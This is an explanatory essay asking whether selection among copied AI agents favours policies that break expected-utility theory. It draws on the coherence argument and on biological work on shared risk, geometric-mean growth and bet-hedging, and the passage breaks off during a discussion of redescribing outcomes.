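# Does selection among AI agents favour policies that violate expected-utility maximisation?

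## Expected utility, selection and the argument that connects them

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under risk. It describes an agent that assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome and chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Economists model consumers and investors this way, and many philosophers treat the theory as a standard of rational choice. Some writers on AI safety also use it to predict that advanced AI systems will behave like expected-utility maximisers, whatever their designers intended, because the processes that produce capable systems will eliminate systems that behave otherwise.

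That is a claim about selection, and biologists and economists have studied selection under risk for decades. The philosopher Samir Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, reviews work by Richard Lewontin and Dan Cohen, John McNamara and Arthur Robson in which natural selection can favour behaviour that looks irrational under expected-utility theory. This can happen when the same chance event affects many individuals of one type at once. AI systems commonly run as many copies of one model, so the result may apply to them as well.

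### The axioms and what they prove

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944. They started from preferences between lotteries and derived the utilities. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Write A ≻ B if the agent strictly prefers lottery A to lottery B, and A ≽ B if it either prefers A or is indifferent. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the compound lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reads these preferences as dispositions to choose, which suits the case of AI because it requires no view about what goes on inside the system. There are four axioms:

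1. Completeness: for all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
3. Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. The agent will give up a middling prospect for a good enough chance of the best one, and will keep it if the risk of the worst is too high.
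4. Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.

The representation theorem links these axioms to utility. In the version that the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives for a finite set of outcomes, any preferences that satisfy all four axioms have a function u, assigning a number to each outcome ω, such that

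L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where L(ω) is the probability of outcome ω under lottery L. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit: au + b, with a positive, does the same work as u. The converse is easy to check, since choosing by a weighted average of fixed numbers satisfies every axiom on the list. So an agent that breaks any one of them has no such function over those outcomes.

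The theorem establishes that a utility function exists which represents the agent's choices, but the agent need not compute one. A lookup table could satisfy the axioms, and so could a trained neural network with nothing inside it that resembles a utility. Okasha points out that orthodox theorists take the same view of people, holding that the function summarises a person's preferences but does not explain them. To predict how AI systems behave, Bales likewise needs only the weaker claim that a system acts as if it maximised expected utility.

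Independence is the most important axiom here because it makes the value of a lottery linear in the probabilities. Suppose the prizes are £0, £40 and £100, with u(£0) = 0 and u(£100) = 1, and an agent is indifferent between £40 for certain and a fair coin toss for £100 or nothing, so that u(£40) = 0.5. Consider a ticket with a 60% chance of £40 and a 40% chance of nothing. Given the other axioms, independence implies that replacing the £40 with the coin toss makes the ticket no better or worse, since the 40% chance of nothing is common to both versions. The new ticket gives a 30% chance of £100, so its value is 0.3, which is 0.6 × 0.5. The same steps work for any chance of £40, so each extra percentage point adds 0.005, whether it raises the chance from 1% to 2% or from 99% to 100%. An agent that values the last percentage point more than the others because it brings certainty violates independence.

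An agent can dislike risk without violating the axioms. The agent in the example treats a toss that pays £50 on average as no better than £40 in hand, and it satisfies all four. Expected utility theory represents this dislike of risk with a function u that rises less steeply as the sums get larger. A very cautious policy can therefore still maximise expected utility, so evidence that selection favours caution does not by itself show that it favours violating the axioms.

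### Policies, variants and selection

A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, including any randomising. Levine writes it as π(a | h), the probability of taking action a after the history h of everything the agent has seen and done so far. A variant is a type of agent, made up of all the copies that follow the same policy. An agent's successors are the copies it leaves in the next period through reproduction, copying or redeployment. Selection occurs when variants differ in their policies, successors keep the policy of the agent they came from, and some policies lead to more successors than others. AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* applies much the same conditions to AI, where traits persist "due to learning or direct copying" and models or behaviours spread when they seem more useful.

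Selection among AI agents can work through copying, training updates or competition for resources, and the mathematics may differ between them.

Copying is the form of selection closest to biological selection. An operator runs several agents on similar jobs, duplicates the ones with the best record and shuts down the rest. The duplicates inherit the policy unchanged, and one can track how a variant fares by counting its copies.

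With training updates, there may be only one model. The training algorithm has it act, scores the result and adjusts the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more probable. This changes the probability of a way of behaving without any agent literally leaving successors, so a separate argument is needed to show that this probability changes as the number of agents in a population would.

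Agents can compete for resources such as money, computing power or customers. A trading agent that makes a profit has more to trade with next month, and a company whose agents lose money can afford to run fewer of them. A variant's share of resources can therefore grow even if no new copies of it are made. Bales expects several of these pressures at once in the development of advanced AI: some developers may use evolutionary algorithms, people choose which systems to keep working on, and money flows to the more capable ones.

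### Independent and shared risk

Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent are at work, and each has a 1% chance of failing in any given week. We also need to know whether the copies fail independently or together.

The failures might come from random tool errors. For example, one copy's database connection drops and its job fails, while the other copies' queries go through. This is independent risk, meaning that one copy's failure doesn't make another's more or less likely. With so many copies, the total varies little, and about 100 fail each week, give or take ten or so.

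The failures might instead come from a flaw in the weights that all the copies share. Suppose the flaw makes the model misread a certain kind of document, and each week there is a 1% chance that such documents start to arrive everywhere. This is shared risk, meaning that a single chance event determines the outcome for all who follow the policy. In most weeks no copy fails, and in about one week in a hundred all 10,000 do.

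In both cases, a single copy faces a 1% chance of failure each week. If the weeks are independent, the copy could not tell from its own record of successes and failures which kind of risk it faces. An expected-utility maximiser that cares only about its own results must value the two cases equally, since they present it with the same lottery, even though they are very different for the variant as a whole.

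Economists call independent risk idiosyncratic and shared risk aggregate, while biologists speak of demographic and environmental stochasticity. Okasha's example of independent risk is predators, which may take one animal and miss the next, and his example of shared risk is a very harsh winter, which can kill a whole population. He notes that most real cases lie somewhere between the purely independent and the purely shared. Deployed AI agents would be such a case if their tools failed at random and they also shared a flaw in their weights.

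### The coherence argument

The argument that ties selection to expected utility has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Optimisation, if it is strong and general enough, removes agents that choose dominated options. An option is dominated if some available alternative is at least as good in every circumstance and better in at least one.
2. Only agents whose choices can be represented as maximising expected utility reliably avoid dominated options.
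3. So sufficiently optimised agents look like expected-utility maximisers.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro put forward the first versions of this argument. Omohundro (2007), *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, claimed that systems which improve themselves converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work in economics. Omohundro (2008), a paper on the "drives" of advanced AI, argued that such systems will represent their goals as utility functions and try to approximate rational economic behaviour. He explained the reasoning most clearly in a March 2008 conference talk, whose transcript was published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He said that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is open to exploitation, meaning that it can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. In markets, other agents have an incentive to find such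 weaknesses and take the money. In nature, competing species do the same, and natural selection then tends to remove the irrational behaviour. Both forces act only on weaknesses that some competitor is exploiting. He thought a machine that inspects and rewrites itself could go further and remove every weakness it can foresee, provided the repair does not take too many resources.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, developed the argument and gave it a slogan, which is also the title of a page on Arbital, a site of explanatory articles, *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. The page's simplest example, credited there to Omohundro, is an agent whose preferences violate transitivity. The agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for a taxi to the city it prefers. After three rides it is back where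 it started and has spent $150.

The page's example for independence adapts a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people would take $1 million for certain over a 90% chance of $5 million. Most would also take a 9% chance of $5 million over a 10% chance of $1 million. But each option in the second pair is a 10% chance of getting the first-pair option with the same prize, and otherwise nothing, so the reversal violates independence. Suppose a switch determines which option in the second pair the agent gets, and it starts on the 10% chance of $1 million. The agent pays a penny to move it to the 9% chance of $5 million. Someone then rolls a ten-sided die. On nine of the ten faces, the agent wins nothing wherever the switch is set. On the tenth, the choice is between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million, so the agent pays another penny to move the switch back. Whatever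 the roll, the agent ends up a penny or two worse off than if it had left the switch alone.

This version requires only that particular losses show up and count against the behaviour that caused them; the optimising process need not aim at rationality. Arbital names several ways this could happen: a goal-seeking agent would prefer to stop wasting money, reinforcement learning would reinforce the less wasteful behaviour, and a fitness criterion would score it higher. Perfect coherence requires too much computation for any real agent, so the claim is only that humans will be unable to predict any large and specific violation. Arbital also concedes that some kind of optimisation might be powerful enough to produce a very capable agent and yet sure to overlook a particular form of incoherence, although the agent would also have to tolerate the flaw rather than repair it.

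John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agency, turned this style of reasoning into a research programme. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) defines a selection theorem as a result about which kinds of agent a process such as natural selection, machine-learning training or the pursuit of profit will favour across a broad class of environments. An agent's kind is its type signature, which covers what structures represent its goals and its model of the world, how these connect to each other, and how they relate to the physical system that carries them. Wentworth's leading example is coherence theorems, though he notes that they do not mention selection. They prove that any strategy not equivalent to expected-utility maximisation is dominated, and he expects selection to pick the dominating strategy, all else equal. His list also includes the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that maximises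 the long-run growth rate of wealth, and an argument that agents with internal state will balance several utility functions instead of maximising one. He regards the existing theorems as incomplete, and thinks that neither the assumptions of the coherence theorems nor the kind of agent they describe quite fits real agents.

Others have since restated the argument in stronger and weaker forms. Bales, who rejects it, separates the claim that each axiom is supported by an exploitation argument from the claim that advanced AI will avoid exploitation. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, argues only for a "coherence pressure" that pushes agents towards expected utility, other things being equal, and may often be too weak to matter. Levine still presents a version of the argument to mathematicians in September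 2026, arguing that an agent with cyclic preferences pays to trade round the cycle and ends up poorer, so competition may, over time, select for agents that are well modelled as maximising an objective.

Shared risk challenges the step from selection to expected utility. When risks strike all copies of a variant together, the variant's long-run growth rate determines whether it takes over. Okasha, following Robson, explains that when shared and independent risks mix, no utility function over a single copy's own results represents the winning policy. Selection would then spread a policy that violates the independence axiom, as judged by each copy's own results, whereas the coherence argument predicts that selection would remove it.

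## How shared risk changes which policy selection favours

Suppose an operator runs three variants side by side. Every copy works for one period and then leaves successors, more of them if it did well. The variants differ only in the risks their copies take:

- Policy S is safe. Every copy leaves 1.6 successors in every period. (This is an average, so ten copies leave sixteen.)
- Policy I takes an independent risk. A copy leaves 2 successors with probability 0.8 and 0.5 with probability 0.2, and each copy gets its own draw.
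- Policy K takes a shared risk. The odds and the numbers are the same as for I, but there is only one draw per period for all the copies of the variant.

A copy that follows policy I and a copy that follows policy K face the same lottery, and each leaves 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7 successors on average. But if the three variants start out equally common, the one that follows I takes over. The one that follows K does worst, even though the safe policy averages only 1.6 successors.

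### The long-run growth rate

The shared state, s, is everything that affects all copies of a variant alike in a given period. It has probability p(s), and r(s) is the variant's mean number of successors per copy when the state is s.

Independent risk affects r(s) only through its average. With 10,000 copies of I, about 8,000 leave 2 successors each and about 2,000 leave 0.5 each, so the next period begins with about 17,000 copies, give or take 60. When I has many copies, we can therefore treat its r(s) as 1.7 in every period, just as r(s) is 1.6 for S. Having many copies doesn't average out K's risk, because they all get the same draw, so 10,000 copies become either 20,000 or 5,000. K has two shared states, with r(good) = 2 and r(bad) = 0.5.

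From period to period these means multiply. A variant that starts with N₀ copies has, after T periods,

N_T = N₀ × r(s₁) × r(s₂) × … × r(s_T)

copies, where s₁ is the state in the first period, s₂ the state in the second, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by T turns the sum into an average:

(1/T) ln(N_T / N₀) = (1/T) [ln r(s₁) + ln r(s₂) + … + ln r(s_T)].

If each period's state is a fresh draw with the same probabilities, then over a long run state s turns up in a fraction p(s) of the periods. By the law of large numbers, the average on the right approaches

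g = Σ p(s) ln r(s)

with probability 1. This is the variant's long-run growth rate, and its exponential is the growth factor per period. For S and I, r(s) never changes, so the growth factors are simply 1.6 and 1.7. For K, g = 0.8 ln 2 + 0.2 ln 0.5 ≈ 0.416, which gives a growth factor of about 1.516.

| Policy | Successors per copy | Who shares a draw | Mean | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
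| I | 2 or 0.5 | nobody | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| S | 1.6 | no draw | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| K | 2 or 0.5 | all copies | 1.7 | about 1.516 |

Small differences in growth factor compound quickly. After 100 periods, 80 good for K and 20 bad, I has about 430 times as many copies as S, and S has about 220 times as many as K. A cap on the total number of copies does not change these ratios if the operator trims every variant by the same proportion.

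Rivoire and Leibler (2010) state a stronger version of the result in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*. For almost every sequence of states, no other policy has a higher long-run growth rate than the one that maximises g, even if the other policy changes over time. A population that starts with many policies almost surely ends up dominated by the one with the highest g. States can depend on earlier states, as long as the process that generates them is stationary (its statistics do not drift) and ergodic (one long history shows the same frequencies as any other). The policy with the highest g must also avoid dying out by chance early on, while few individuals follow it.

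The expected number of copies is a poor guide to which policy selection favours. K and I have the same expected size after T periods, 1.7 to the power T. Over ten periods that is about 202 copies for each original, but the most likely result for K, eight good periods and two bad, is only 64, while S has 110 for certain. Nearly nine tenths of K's expected size comes from runs with at most one bad period, which happen less than 40% of the time. As runs get longer, the expectation depends on increasingly rare histories.

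Lewontin and Cohen (1969) showed in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its probability of extinction approaches one. Suppose a variant has 10,000 copies, and in each period a shared draw gives every copy either 2 successors or 0.4, with equal probability. The mean is 1.2, so after 100 periods the variant's expected size is over 800 billion copies. But its growth factor is √(2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.894, and a typical history of 50 good and 50 bad periods reduces the 10,000 copies to about a seventh of one copy, which in practice means the variant has disappeared.

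Lewontin and Cohen's model includes only shared risk. John McNamara (1995) and Arthur Robson (1996) analysed models in which every individual also faces independent risks within each shared state, and both arrived at the criterion g above. McNamara also rewrote g as an average with altered state probabilities, which matters for attempts to recover a utility function. In *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, Robson proved that selection in a fixed environment favours the type with the most expected offspring, and that this leads to expected utility. In a random environment, the favoured type is less averse to independent risk than to risk that is correlated across individuals, and its choices do not satisfy the expected utility theorem.

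One has to average in the right order, taking the arithmetic mean across the copies within each shared state and then the geometric mean, which suits quantities that multiply, across the states. Biologists often shorten this to the slogan that selection maximises geometric mean fitness. The evolutionary biologist Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, thinks the slogan misleads as often as it helps. Policy I wins because its copies' good and bad draws offset each other within every period. Applying the slogan to a single copy's results misses this offsetting, so I gets the same score as K, 1.516, and seems to lose to S.

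### How much variation costs

An example from Frank shows how variation in offspring number reduces growth. An individual with two offspring, each of which has two, has four grandchildren (2 × 2). An individual with three offspring, each of which has one, has only three (3 × 1), although both lines average two offspring per generation. For a series with mean μ and variance σ², the geometric mean is approximately μ − σ²/2μ when the variance is small compared with the mean.

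In the 1970s the geneticist John Gillespie worked out what the variance costs under each kind of risk. When all the risk is shared, selection favours the type with the higher value of

μ − σ²/2,

and when all of it is independent, the type with the higher value of

μ − σ²/N,

where N is the size of the population. The theoretical ecologist Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, sets out the conditions. The first formula assumes an infinitely large population and a mean close to 1, which is why the μ under σ² has dropped out. The second is for a finite population in which all the variation is between individuals of the same generation. It has a penalty because a finite number of independent draws never cancels out completely, though in a large population the remainder is tiny. With 10,000 copies, a given variance costs 5,000 times as much if the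 copies share it as it does if each bears it separately.

These formulas are rough for the running example. K has a mean of 1.7 and a variance of 0.36, so μ − σ²/2μ is 1.594. This is correctly below S's 1.6, but only just, and it is well above the true figure of 1.516. The approximation doesn't account for K's bad draw being much further from the mean than its good one, which makes the estimate too high. Gillespie's version has the same flaw, but it also exaggerates the penalty for variance when the mean is well above 1. The two errors happen to almost cancel here, giving 1.52.

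Schreiber joins Gillespie's two formulas into one that also covers partly shared risks:

μ − ρσ²/2 − (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

Here σ² is the variance of one individual's output over all times and places, and ρ is the correlation between the outputs of two randomly chosen individuals of the same type and generation. When ρ = 0, only the independent penalty remains, and when ρ = 1, only the shared penalty does. In a large population the last term hardly matters, so the penalty for a risk is roughly proportional to ρ.

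Suppose a policy between I and K has the same odds as both. In a fraction c of periods, chosen at random, a single draw applies to every copy, and in the rest each copy gets its own draw. The correlation between two copies' results is then c, and the policy's growth rate is a weighted average of K's and I's. It equals S's growth rate when c is about 0.53. Selection favours the risky policy below that value and the safe one above it, even though each copy faces the same lottery whatever the value of c.

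### The missing utility function

No utility function of a copy's own number of successors can reproduce the ranking that selection favours. Selection ranks I above S and S above K. But for any utility function u, I and K have the same expected utility, 0.8u(2) + 0.2u(0.5), while S has utility u(1.6). To match selection's ranking, u(1.6) would have to be both lower and higher than 0.8u(2) + 0.2u(0.5), which is impossible.

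It takes all three policies to show this, because any two of them fit expected utility. If the only options were I and S, the utility could be the number of successors, 1.7 against 1.6. If they were S and K, it could be the logarithm of that number, 0.470 against 0.416, and the preference for S would be ordinary risk aversion. Okasha shows more generally that selection favours the choices of an agent whose utility is its number of offspring when risk is purely independent, and those of an agent whose utility is the logarithm of that number when risk is purely shared. Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility in 1738, and some writers have taken the result for shared risk as an evolutionary foundation for it. Okasha objects that they overlook that this result fails once any independent risk is mixed in.

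The reason is visible in the form that the criterion takes in a survey by Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*. There, individuals face gambles over goods such as food, and a bundle of goods x gives an individual ψ(x) expected offspring. If q(x | s) is the chance of getting x in shared state s, the growth rate is

Σ p(s) ln [Σ q(x | s) ψ(x)],

where the outer sum runs over the states and the inner one over the bundles. Within a single state, the inner sum is an expected utility, with ψ as the utility function. But the logarithm stands between the two sums, so one cannot multiply p(s) by q(x | s) to get the overall chance of x and then take a single average. To evaluate a gamble, one has to know how its risk divides into shared and independent parts, and the individual's own odds do not contain that information.

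Selection therefore favours individuals that prefer an independent risk to a shared one, even when their own prospects are identical under both. Robson and Robalino (2025) point out in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* that in this sense the individuals' preferences are not purely selfish, although the model contains no altruism and success depends only on the number of descendants. Rivoire and Leibler argue similarly that the growth rate belongs to a policy that spreads through a population, so we should not try to interpret the behaviour of the population's members as maximising an individual utility function.

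In this first violation, a copy could not notice any mistake in its own choices. To the copy, I and K are the same lottery, so it may break the tie either way. The only problem is that how it breaks the tie matters more than the difference between 1.6 and 1.7. The next violation contradicts the independence axiom directly.

### Hedging with private coins

Without policy I, only S and K are left. S has the higher growth factor, 1.6 against 1.516. But a variant does better if each copy randomises independently in each period, following K with probability 4/11 and S with probability 7/11, than if all copies always follow S.

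In a large variant, 4/11 of the copies then follow K in any given period. In a good period for K, the variant's mean output is (7/11) × 1.6 + (4/11) × 2 ≈ 1.745. In a bad one, it is (7/11) × 1.6 + (4/11) × 0.5 = 1.2. The growth rate is 0.8 ln 1.745 + 0.2 ln 1.2 ≈ 0.482, and the growth factor is about 1.619, higher than that of either S or K alone. A share of 4/11 maximises growth, because a smaller share gives up some of K's higher average output and a larger one lowers output too much in bad periods.

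This result violates expected-utility maximisation, because the expected utility of a mixture is a weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts and so can't exceed that of the better part. Specifically, it violates the independence axiom. Selection favours S over K, and independence requires that ranking to hold when each is mixed with S in the same proportions. Since mixing S with S just gives S, S should rank above a mixture of 4/11 K and 7/11 S, but selection favours the mixture.

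Biologists call this kind of policy bet-hedging. *Hedging one's evolutionary bets, revisited* traces the term to a commentary by Montgomery Slatkin on one of Gillespie's models. It covers any trade-off in which selection favours a lower variance despite a lower mean. In that broad sense S is itself a hedge against K, though some authors reserve the term for randomised policies. The mixture has a lower average output than K, 1.636 against 1.7, but its variance across the shared states is only 0.048, compared with K's 0.36.

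Cohen's 1966 paper *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* models an annual plant whose seeds can either germinate, with a yield that depends on the conditions that year, or stay dormant in the soil, where some decay. It derives the fraction that should germinate for the fastest long-term growth. Robson retells an example by William Cooper and Robert Kaplan in which winters are snowy or clear with equal probability. Animals that turn white in the autumn survive only snowy winters, and animals that stay dark survive only clear ones. A type that always turns white or always stays dark is certain to die out eventually. A type whose members each turn white with probability one half loses half its members every winter but never all of them.

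A model by Theodore Bergstrom, also in Robson's survey, shows that the policy that gives an individual its best chance of survival can differ from the one that is best for population growth. Squirrels must gather nuts for a winter that is usually short but occasionally long. Gathering is dangerous, and only half of the squirrels that gather enough for a long winter survive the autumn, against three quarters of those that gather enough for a short one. Squirrels with the smaller store starve if the winter is long. If long winters come once in a hundred years, a squirrel's chance of surviving the year is 50% with the large store and about 74% with the small one, so a squirrel maximising its own chance of survival would always choose the small store. A population that did so would die in the first long winter. The best policy for growth is for each squirrel to prepare for a long winter with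 three times the probability of one occurring, here 3%, so that some squirrels survive when a long winter comes.

All of this depends on the coins being private. Suppose instead that the whole variant shares one coin, so that every copy follows K in 4/11 of periods and S in the rest. Each copy still faces the same lottery as with a private coin: 1.6 successors with probability 7/11, 2 with probability 16/55 and 0.5 with probability 4/55. But the variant is never spread over both policies at once. Over a long run it grows at K's rate 4/11 of the time and at S's rate 7/11 of the time, which gives a growth factor of about 1.569, lower than if it followed S throughout. A common coin always produces a weighted average of the two growth rates, so it can't beat the better of them. With private coins, the averaging happens inside the logarithm, separately in each shared state, and the logarithm of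 an average exceeds the average of the logarithms whenever the outputs differ. For software agents, this means that each copy needs its own source of random numbers, because copies that start from the same random seed and otherwise run identically all get the same coin flips.

An investor gets the benefit without tossing coins, by putting 4/11 of the money into one asset and 7/11 into the other. Rivoire and Leibler point out that an investor decides centrally for every unit of currency, whereas the members of a population act separately, each on its own copy of the policy and often on its own noisy perception of the environment. This noise can be useful, because individuals that perceive the same conditions differently do not all make the same mistake. In Rivoire and Leibler's model, a population can in effect have more accurate information than any of its members.

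How strongly risk must be shared before selection favours hedging depends on the case. In an example that Schreiber analyses, wet and dry conditions are equally likely. One type consists only of wet specialists, which have a relative output of 1 when it is wet and 0.6 when it is dry. A second type produces individuals at random, three quarters of them wet specialists and one quarter dry specialists. The dry specialists have an output of 0.55 when it is wet and 1 when it is dry. The pure wet type has the higher mean output, 0.8 against about 0.794, and it wins if each individual meets wet or dry conditions independently. If the whole population shares the same wet or dry year, the mixed type wins because its average output varies less, between about 0.89 and 0.7. In a population of 500, the mixed type starts to win when the correlation between the conditions that two individuals meet reaches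 about 0.4. This threshold is lower in larger populations.

The mixed type succeeds because its members respond differently to the same weather. The correlation between their outputs is only about 0.2, even though they all experience the same conditions each year, whereas for either specialist it is 1. Frank treats this as the general principle behind bet-hedging. The variance of a type's average output is the variance of one individual's output multiplied by the correlation between individuals, so a policy can reduce the average's variance by making copies behave less alike, even if each individual's own risk stays the same.

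### A better lottery that loses

The third violation is the hardest to reconcile with ordinary ideas of rational choice. Consider a slightly improved K, whose shared draw gives 2.05 successors instead of 2 in good periods and 0.55 instead of 0.5 in bad ones, at the same odds as before. This lottery first-order stochastically dominates I, meaning that its chance of giving a copy at least any given number of successors is never lower than I's, and for some numbers is higher. Every expected-utility maximiser whose utility rises with its own number of successors must therefore prefer the improved K to I.

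Selection still favours policy I. The improved policy has a growth rate of 0.8 ln 2.05 + 0.2 ln 0.55 ≈ 0.455, which gives a growth factor of about 1.576, compared with 1.7 for policy I. Even if both of K's original numbers were 12% higher, policy I would still take over.

Robson found that selection in a random environment can favour a stochastically dominated gamble. Okasha works through Robson's example, which compares two lotteries with equally likely outcomes. In the first, everyone in the population leaves 9 offspring or everyone leaves 1. In the second, each individual separately leaves 8.5 or 1. Selection favours the second because its growth factor is 4.75, compared with √9 = 3 for the first, even though the first stochastically dominates it. Okasha adds that choosing the second also violates the independence axiom, because anyone who satisfies that axiom and prefers more offspring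 to fewer will respect stochastic dominance.

The coherence argument, however, relies on a different kind of dominance, which compares options circumstance by circumstance. By that standard the improved K does not dominate I. When the shared draw goes badly, all copies following K leave 0.55 successors, while four fifths of the copies following I leave 2. If one policy gave each copy at least as many successors as another for every shared state and every private draw, its r(s) would be at least as high in every state, and its growth rate would be at least as high too. Selection of this kind therefore never favours a policy that is dominated circumstance by circumstance. The argument's first premise holds in the model. The problem is with its second premise, that only expected-utility maximisers reliably avoid dominated options. The hedging variant also avoids them, yet no utility function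 over a copy's own successors represents its preference for the mixture over both S and K.

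## Can a utility function be recovered by redescribing the outcomes?

In all three violations, the outcome of a copy's choice is defined as the number of successors it leaves. But the axioms can be applied to any set of outcomes, and preferences that violate independence over one set may satisfy it over another. A guest who takes an apple from a bowl of two but not from a bowl of one looks inconsistent until we count "an apple" and "the last apple" as different outcomes. Okasha calls it a familiar moral that enlarging the set of possibilities can often remove an apparent irrationality.

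The violations therefore rule out only utility functions defined over a copy's own successors. Utility functions defined over other things can represent the favoured policy, wholly or in part. These functions differ in how much they require of the agent and in how much behaviour they still rule out.

### Output relative to the population

McNamara's 1995 analysis replaces the true probability p(s) of each shared state with a weight p*(s), proportional to

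p(s) / r̄(s),

where r̄(s) is the average output of the whole population in that state. As Okasha explains, the policy with the highest long-run growth rate then also has the highest value of Σ p*(s) r(s). This is a weighted average with no logarithm in it, but it gives extra weight to states in which the population does badly.

To see where the weights come from, take a variant that already follows the best available policy (which may be a mixture), with output r̂(s) in state s. Let a small fraction ε of its copies switch to an alternative with output r(s). The growth rate becomes

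Σ p(s) ln [(1 − ε) r̂(s) + ε r(s)],

which for small ε differs from the old rate by about ε × [Σ p(s) r(s)/r̂(s) − 1]. If the original policy was the best, no switch can raise the growth rate, so Σ p(s) r(s)/r̂(s) cannot exceed 1 for any alternative. The ratio inside the sum is the alternative's relative output in a population that follows the best policy.

In the running example, with only S and K available, the best mix has average outputs of about 1.745 in good periods and 1.2 in bad ones. Dividing the probabilities by these averages gives 0.458 and 0.167, and scaling the results to sum to 1 gives weights of about 0.733 and 0.267. Bad periods therefore count as if they came up 27% of the time instead of 20%. At these weights K is worth 0.733 × 2 + 0.267 × 0.5 = 1.6, the same as S.

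One can also attach the division by r̄(s) to the outcome and leave the probabilities alone, which makes the sum the expected relative output, Σ p(s) × [r(s)/r̄(s)]. Alan Grafen took up McNamara's result in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy, and bet-hedging* (1999). Philip Curry drew on Grafen in *Decision making under uncertainty and the evolution of interdependent preferences* (2001), and argued that selection favours expected-utility maximisers after all, provided that their utility depends on how many offspring they have relative to the population average. Allen Orr's *Absolute fitness, relative fitness, and utility* (2007) belongs to the same line of work. Okasha sees no contradiction between Curry and Robson, because the prizes in Robson's lotteries are numbers of offspring, while Curry divides those numbers by the population average.

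Whether this recovers the favoured policy depends on what the rest of the population is doing. The expected relative output of a copy that follows S or K changes with the share of copies that already follow K:

| Share of copies following K | Expected relative output of S | Expected relative output of K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.063 |
| 4/11 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1.016 | 0.984 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1 |

At the optimal mix, S and K tie. An agent that maximises expected relative output is then indifferent between following S, following K and tossing a coin of any bias to choose between them, so its utility function gives it no reason to follow K with probability 4/11 in particular. The mix resembles an equilibrium in a game, in that a copy does better with K when K's share is below 4/11 and better with S when it is above. But if all the copies read the same figures and respond in the same way, they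 will all switch to K and then all switch back. Something other than the utility function, such as an inherited coin with the right bias, has to hold the share at 4/11.

Expected relative output also cannot rank whole variants. In the table's top row, where every copy follows S, a copy that switches to K has an expected relative output above 1, yet a variant that always follows K loses to one that always follows S. Both facts hold because relative output measures the effect of switching one copy or a small fraction of copies. Switching a small fraction to K helps a variant that otherwise follows S, but switching every copy harms it. Ranking whole variants requires the average logarithm of relative output, which brings back the logarithm that the redescription was meant to remove. Okasha's claim that selection maximises expected relative fitness is strictly true only against a population that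 already follows the winning policy.

This kind of utility function also differs from the ones economists usually write down, because the value of a result depends on what everyone else got. A copy that leaves 0.5 successors in a bad period has a relative output of about 0.42 if the population follows the optimal mix and exactly 1 if everyone follows K. To choose well, the copy must know the population's average output in each state. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, think it implausible that individuals had this knowledge for most of our evolutionary past. This may be less of an obstacle for software agents, since an operator can measure the copies' average output and report it to each one.

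### The variant as the agent

Another response is to treat the whole variant as a single agent whose outcome in state s is its average output r(s), and to give it the utility function ln r(s). Its expected utility is then Σ p(s) ln r(s), which is the long-run growth rate, so expected utility ranks policies exactly as selection does.

All three violations disappear at this level. For the variant, policy I yields a certain 1.7 and K is a gamble between 2 and 0.5, so the variant can prefer one to the other without treating identical lotteries differently. The improved version of K no longer dominates I, because its bad result of 0.55 is worse than 1.7. When each copy tosses a private coin to choose between S and K, the variant gets a blend of their outputs that neither policy offers, rather than a lottery between them. The variant faces that lottery only when all the copies share one coin, and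 the lottery never beats the better of the two policies, as independence requires.

A puzzle about copied people shows why the axiom fails for the copy and holds for the variant. *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (Wei Dai, 2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, considers uncertainty about where or when one is in the world, rather than about what the world is like. Someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, button B gives them vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works, so you press C.

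Let p be the probability that you are the original, and treat the two rooms as the two branches of a lottery. You would rather have vaccine A in your room if the person in the other room gets B, and B if the other person gets A. Independence forbids this reversal, because it requires your preference between A and B in one branch to stay the same whatever the other branch contains. Dai argues that the axiom makes sense when the branches are alternative possible worlds, because only one of them is actual and what would have happened in the other gives no reason to choose differently. But both rooms are actual, and what happens in one can affect the value of what happens in the other.

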